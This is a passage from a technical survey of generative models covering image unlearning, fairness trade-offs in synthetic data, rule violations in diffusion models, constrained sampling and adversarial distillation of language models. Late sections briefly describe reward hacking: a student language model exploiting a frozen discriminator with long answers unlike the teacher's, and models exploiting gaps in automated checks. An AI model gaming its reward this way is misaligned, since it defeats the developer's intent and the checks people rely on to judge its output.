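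Filtering the training data does not reliably prevent a model from generating unsafe images. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model, was trained on images filtered by automated classifiers to remove sexual content. In a test reported by *SafeRedir* (2026), a detector found 23.28% more nudity in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 than in images from the baseline model.

Machine unlearning changes a generator after it has been trained. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) distinguishes data unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples, from class unlearning, which removes a whole category. A hospital could use data unlearning after a patient withdraws consent, and a company could use class unlearning to enforce a ban on nudity. Ideally, the result is the same as if the model had been trained without the unwanted material, but no retraining is needed.

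Most recent studies of image unlearning concern diffusion models. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* notes that only a few papers address class unlearning in one-step generators such as GANs, so there is little evidence on how well it would work for them. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested unlearning on nudity, a painter's style and parachutes, and found that some methods left the unwanted content in place, some damaged other parts of the picture, and some ruined the image quality.

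Success is also hard to verify. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) uses an external classifier to check that generated images no longer show the forgotten class. Such a test can miss content the classifier doesn't recognise, and it covers only the images the researchers generated. If training uses the same classifier, the generator may also learn to exploit its errors.

Screening outputs leaves the generator unchanged. Suppose 1% of a GAN's images are banned, and a filter catches 95% of those but rejects 2% of the harmless ones. About one in 1,900 of the images that pass will still be banned. The filter can also disturb a quota. If it wrongly rejects 10% of the harmless images of one group but 2% of the others, a group that made up 20% of the harmless images will make up 18.7% of those that pass. Anyone who has a copy of the generator can also run it without the filter, which is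 the main reason to prefer unlearning when a company publishes its model's weights.

### When definitions of fairness conflict

Critics object that a developer cannot simply "make the data fair", because reasonable definitions of fairness contradict one another. Suppose 50% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B would repay a loan. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups. Equalised odds requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval, $t$, in both groups, and that those who wouldn't also have the same chance, $f$. To satisfy both definitions, a bank needs

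$$0.5t + 0.5f = 0.3t + 0.7f$$

which is true only if $t = f$. People who would repay then have no better chance of a loan than people who wouldn't, so the decisions are useless to the bank. It has to give up one definition or accept an approximation to both.

Equality of opportunity is a weaker requirement that concerns only $t$. A bank with perfect foresight would satisfy it by approving exactly those who would repay, but its approval rates would be 50% and 30%. The bank could meet both requirements by approving 80% of those who would repay in each group, plus 23% of those in group B who wouldn't. It would then refuse some applicants in group B who would repay while lending to others who wouldn't.

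Developers who use these methods must choose a definition of fairness. *Fairness GAN* (2018) has one loss for demographic parity and another for equality of opportunity, and the second applies only to generated rows with a positive decision. DECAF does not support equality of opportunity, because that definition depends on the errors of a classifier trained later. A bank's records may also lack the data needed to assess equality of opportunity, since nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

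The best reply to the objection is that using an ordinary GAN is also a choice, since it reproduces whatever disparities the data contain. Stating a definition of fairness doesn't resolve the moral disagreement, but it lets people inspect and dispute that definition. They can do so only if the publisher releases the definition and the causal graph along with the table. Van Breugel and colleagues also say that fairness depends on the task and context and needs public debate.

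In one version of their Adult experiment, Golob and colleagues accepted occupation and capital gains, among other factors, as legitimate reasons for a difference in income. In another, they accepted only years of education and hours worked per week. Critics who think discrimination affects which occupations are open to women can object to the longer list. The developer of a causal GAN can then use the shorter list to generate a new table without retraining the model.

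## Do diffusion and language models have the same weakness?

On tabular data, generators without a discriminator broke rules about as often as GANs, which suggests that the cause is learning from examples rather than the adversarial objective. Diffusion models allow a similar test on images because they also learn from examples without a discriminator. They break rules too, producing hands with the wrong number of fingers, duplicate objects and illegal chess positions.

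### How a diffusion model ends up between two possibilities

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ and trains a network to predict the noise. The mixture at step $t$ is $x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$, where $a_t$ falls from almost 1 (hardly any noise) to almost 0 (hardly any image). Training minimises the average squared error of the prediction $\epsilon_\theta$:

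$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\big]$$

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. The noise it predicts also gives the score, the direction in which the probability of the noisy data rises fastest. Like a GAN's value function, its training objective has no term that refers to a rule.

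Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers in three clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 was therefore ten standard deviations from the nearest centre and never occurred in the data. Some of the 100 million numbers the model generated still fell between the clusters, which the researchers call mode interpolation. It became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps or a wider gap between clusters.

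Near the end of generation, the network has to estimate which cluster a number belongs to. The correct probability that it belongs to the cluster around 2, calculated from the two bell curves, rises from 10% to 90% as the number increases by about 0.01 near 1.5. The network learned a smoother transition, which left some numbers in the gap. When Aithal and colleagues used the exact score instead of the network, no numbers landed there, so the error came from the network's approximation, not the denoising procedure. A GAN's generator has a similar difficulty because it is continuous.

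Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, derive a lower limit on the probability density of an output at distance $d$ from realistic data:

$$p(x) \ge C\exp\!\big(-Sd - \tfrac{L}{2}d^2\big) > 0$$

$C$ is the lowest density at the edge of the realistic region, $S$ is the largest size of the score, and $L$ is the fastest the score can change. Under these assumptions, a diffusion model therefore can't satisfy a hard constraint without an extra step. But the limit can be extremely small, so we can't tell from it how common violations are.

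### Measured violation rates

*Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) built three datasets with fixed rules about how many objects an image can contain. Bhosale and colleagues used images of playing cards and chessboards, which a program can check. The training images obeyed the rules in every case below.

| Training images | Rule | Generated images that broke it |
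|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes (Aithal and colleagues) | No shape appears twice | about 5% |
| Mugs, apples and clocks (Fu and colleagues) | At least one object, no two of a kind | 5% to 10% |
| Hands (Fu and colleagues) | Five fingers | 11% to 16% |
| Playing cards (Bhosale and colleagues) | Symbols match the card | 18% and 22% |
| Chessboards (Bhosale and colleagues) | The position is legal | 12% and 71% |

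The two chess figures come from a model that works on a compressed version of the image and one that works directly on pixels. Both learn to remove noise, so the sixfold difference shows how much a model's design can matter even when the training objective is nearly the same. The experiments compare only diffusion models, so they show that this kind of error can occur without a discriminator, but not whether a GAN trained on the same chessboards would make more or fewer errors.

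The hands also show that image quality is a poor guide to validity. Fu and colleagues separated hands with the wrong number of fingers from hands too distorted to count. FID rose and fell closely with the share of distorted hands, but its relationship with wrong counts was weak and changed direction between datasets. When they trained a model to generate an outline of each hand along with the photograph, wrong counts fell from 16.0% to 9.7% in one setting, while FID worsened from 23.4 to 32.1.

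They also report that extra denoising steps often increase wrong finger counts. With one fast method, going from 25 to 100 steps raised the error rate from 13.0% to 14.6%. But the share of distorted hands fell from 18.1% to 10.6%, so more hands had fingers that could be counted. Among those hands, the error rate rose only from 15.8% to 16.3%, so most of the apparent increase comes from the way they calculated the rate.

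The original 1,000-step method did best, with 10.8% wrong counts. Unlike the fast methods, it adds a little fresh noise at each step. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) explains that this noise can push a sample away from the midpoint between two clusters, where a method without noise may get stuck.

Bhosale and colleagues reduced errors by training the score to change more sharply. The share of illegal chess positions fell from 71% to 56% for the pixel model and from 11.7% to 9.3% for the other model. In a separate experiment, they generated 15,000 images of cards, discarded the invalid ones, added the rest to the training set and retrained the model from scratch. The violation rate fell from 7.98% in the first round to 1.07% in the sixth. A program that can check the cards could also discard the remaining invalid images.

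### Approximate rules and exact ones

Diffusion models can learn a rule roughly without learning it exactly. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, trained a model on simple pictures of a sun, a pole and its shadow. Only one of the 2,000 pictures it generated had the sun and shadow on the same side of the pole, although 30% lacked one of the three objects or were otherwise unusable.

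The shadow's length was much less reliable. In the training pictures, the heights of the sun and the pole determined it exactly. Only ten generated pictures came within 1% of the correct ratio. That is a strict test for images 32 pixels wide, but the generated pictures also did worse on a looser measure, the coefficient of determination ($R^2$), which is 1 for a perfect fit. It was close to 1 for the training pictures and 0.85 for the generated ones. In three similar tasks it was between 0.57 and 0.83.

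Han and colleagues also prove that a simple two-layer network keeps a constant error on a rule of this kind, however long it trains. That network computes the output for each patch of the image from that patch alone, so it can't compare the two patches that the rule connects. Practical networks process the whole image together, so the proof is weak evidence about them, and the experiments are better evidence of a general problem.

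Larger systems make comparable mistakes. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) describes images in which each written symbol is correct but the symbols together make no sense. *PVBench* (2026) tested six video generators and found that they generally scored lower on physics than on visual quality and had particular trouble with collisions and conservation laws. In *Principia* (2026), vision-language models, which can answer questions about a video, were no better at detecting physical inconsistencies than the generators were at avoiding them. However, *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes recent video generators as markedly more capable than those in an earlier physics benchmark.

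### Correcting the image at every step

A GAN produces its output in one pass, so a developer can correct only the result. A diffusion model has many intermediate results. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, correct each of them with a projection, which replaces an invalid point with the nearest valid one. If $P_C$ is the projection onto the allowed set $C$, $s_\theta$ the learned score and $\gamma_t$ the step size, each update is

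$$x \leftarrow P_C\big(x + \gamma_t\, s_\theta(x,t) + \sqrt{2\gamma_t}\,\epsilon\big)$$

Suppose an intermediate row has a maximum haemoglobin of 11.8 and a minimum of 12.6. The projection moves both to 12.2. The next update can separate them again, towards a gap that suits the patient's other values. If a GAN has its constraint layer at the end, no later step can separate them.

For convex sets, such as those defined by linear inequalities, the final output is guaranteed to be valid. This guarantee is no stronger than a constraint layer's, and the last projection alone would provide it. The earlier projections help keep the output realistic. In a test with microscope images of a material, Christopher and colleagues required an exact share of damaged pixels. A single projection at the end visibly reduced image quality, while repeated projection met the requirement with about the same quality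 as an unconstrained model. However, they measured realism with FID, which might not reveal margins piled up on a boundary.

The proof doesn't cover sets with gaps or holes. In one such task, the model had to plan paths on two maps around obstacles that weren't present in training. All the paths with repeated projection avoided the obstacles, compared with 77.1% of an ordinary diffusion model's paths on one map and 53.3% on the other. A single projection at the end didn't help, because the program that searches for a nearby valid path can fail if it starts from a bad one.

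Christopher and colleagues also measured the average time to generate one sample:

| Task | Ordinary conditional model | Repeated projection |
|---|---|---|
| Material images | 18.5 s | 26.9 s |
| Video of a falling object | 35.3 s | 48.9 s |
| Paths around obstacles | 0.56 s | 383 s |
| Human movement | 13.8 s | 682 s |

The time that projection adds depends mostly on how hard it is to find the nearest valid point. For the material images, the same model took 26.0 seconds with only a final projection, so the earlier projections added less than a second. Christopher and colleagues had not optimised their code, and the two slowest tasks ran their projections on ordinary processors rather than graphics chips. Even so, the constraint layer for tables usually added at most 0.03 seconds per 1,000 rows. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a constraint layer is clearly faster where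 it applies.

Later work supports correcting during generation. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* built exact sampling from the allowed set into the denoising process, which guaranteed valid images and improved their quality. Using exact sampling only at the last step of a faster sampler gave the same guarantee but did not improve quality.

### Turning a diffusion model into a one-step generator

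Adversarial training is still in use as a way to speed up diffusion models. In distillation, a "student" network learns to produce in one or a few steps what a slow "teacher" produces in many. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) gives the objective of one method, adversarial diffusion distillation:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is an ordinary GAN loss with real images, and $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures the difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions. Neither term checks whether an image follows a rule. *NitroFusion* (2024) uses the teacher's images as the "real" ones, so a perfect student would also reproduce the teacher's errors. If 11% of the hands in the teacher's images had the wrong number of fingers, 11% of the hands in the student's images would too.

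According to *Multi-student Diffusion Distillation for Better One-step Generators* (2024), the adversarial loss makes the student's images sharper and more realistic, and works best late in training. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) reports that direct adversarial training collapsed, so the researchers first distilled the teacher without a discriminator. This gave very blurry samples but a good starting point. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) combines a discriminator with a loss based on the reverse KL divergence, which does little to discourage omissions.

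These findings concern sharpness and realism rather than violation rates, so they don't settle whether students break more rules than their teachers. Students might, because a one-step student, like a GAN's generator, can produce outputs between separate groups. It also has no intermediate steps that a developer could project onto the constraints, so the developer can only correct the final output.

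### Training a language model against a discriminator

Language models can also learn from a discriminator. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used one to train smaller models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, whose answers they could read but whose internal probabilities they couldn't. Their method is called Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). For a prompt $x$, a teacher's answer $y$ and a student's answer $G(x)$, the objective is

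$$\max_G \min_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(y) - D(G(x))\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer higher, and the student learns to raise its own score. Because words are discrete, the student learns by reinforcement learning, as ORGAN's molecule generator did.

On 500 held-out prompts, GAD raised GPT-4o's average rating of a 14-billion-parameter student from 50.0 to 52.1. The usual method, which simply trains the student on the teacher's answers, reached 50.6. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7, but the student's small lead means little because Ye and colleagues chose the saved version of each student with the highest rating. Human judges also preferred the GAD student's answers in most comparisons. These ratings cover each answer as a whole and don't separately count false statements or broken instructions.

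The objective rewards resemblance to the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher gives an answer with probability $p$ and the student gives it with probability $q$, the ideal discriminator's score is $\log(p/q)$ plus a constant. Suppose the teacher gives a false answer 10% of the time and the student gives it 5% of the time. The false answer gets a reward of log 2, or 0.69, while the correct one gets log(0.90/0.95), or −0.05. Training would push the student to make the mistake more often.

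The discriminator has to keep learning during training. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words) that no longer resembled the teacher's. They saw no such problem over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward also depends on which student answers the discriminator trains on, and proposes reusing comparisons to make the reward more stable. *TAD* (2026) applies a similar learned reward to robots.

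### Rewards from a program that checks the answer

For some tasks, a program can calculate the reward instead. It can compare a sum with the known result, run code on test cases, or check each step of a formal proof. The chemistry program that scored ORGAN's molecules played the same role.

How much the program can establish depends on what it checks. A correct proof checker establishes that a proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions. Test cases establish much less, because a sorting program may pass ten tests and still fail on an empty list. A correct final number doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound. A model can exploit these gaps, so a program that applies its check exactly may still be a poor measure of what the developer wants.

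A discriminator can't guarantee any of this. A high score means only that one imperfect network rated the answer as more like the teacher's than the student's answers usually are. But a discriminator can provide a reward for qualities that no program can check, such as the tone of a letter.

Rewarding a model for passing a check is a soft constraint in either case, because the trained model can still answer a new question wrongly. A developer who needs a guarantee has to run the checking program on every answer and discard the failures. Ye and colleagues compared GAD with ordinary imitation and with a frozen discriminator, but not with a reward from a checking program, so their results can't show which kind of reward leaves fewer errors.
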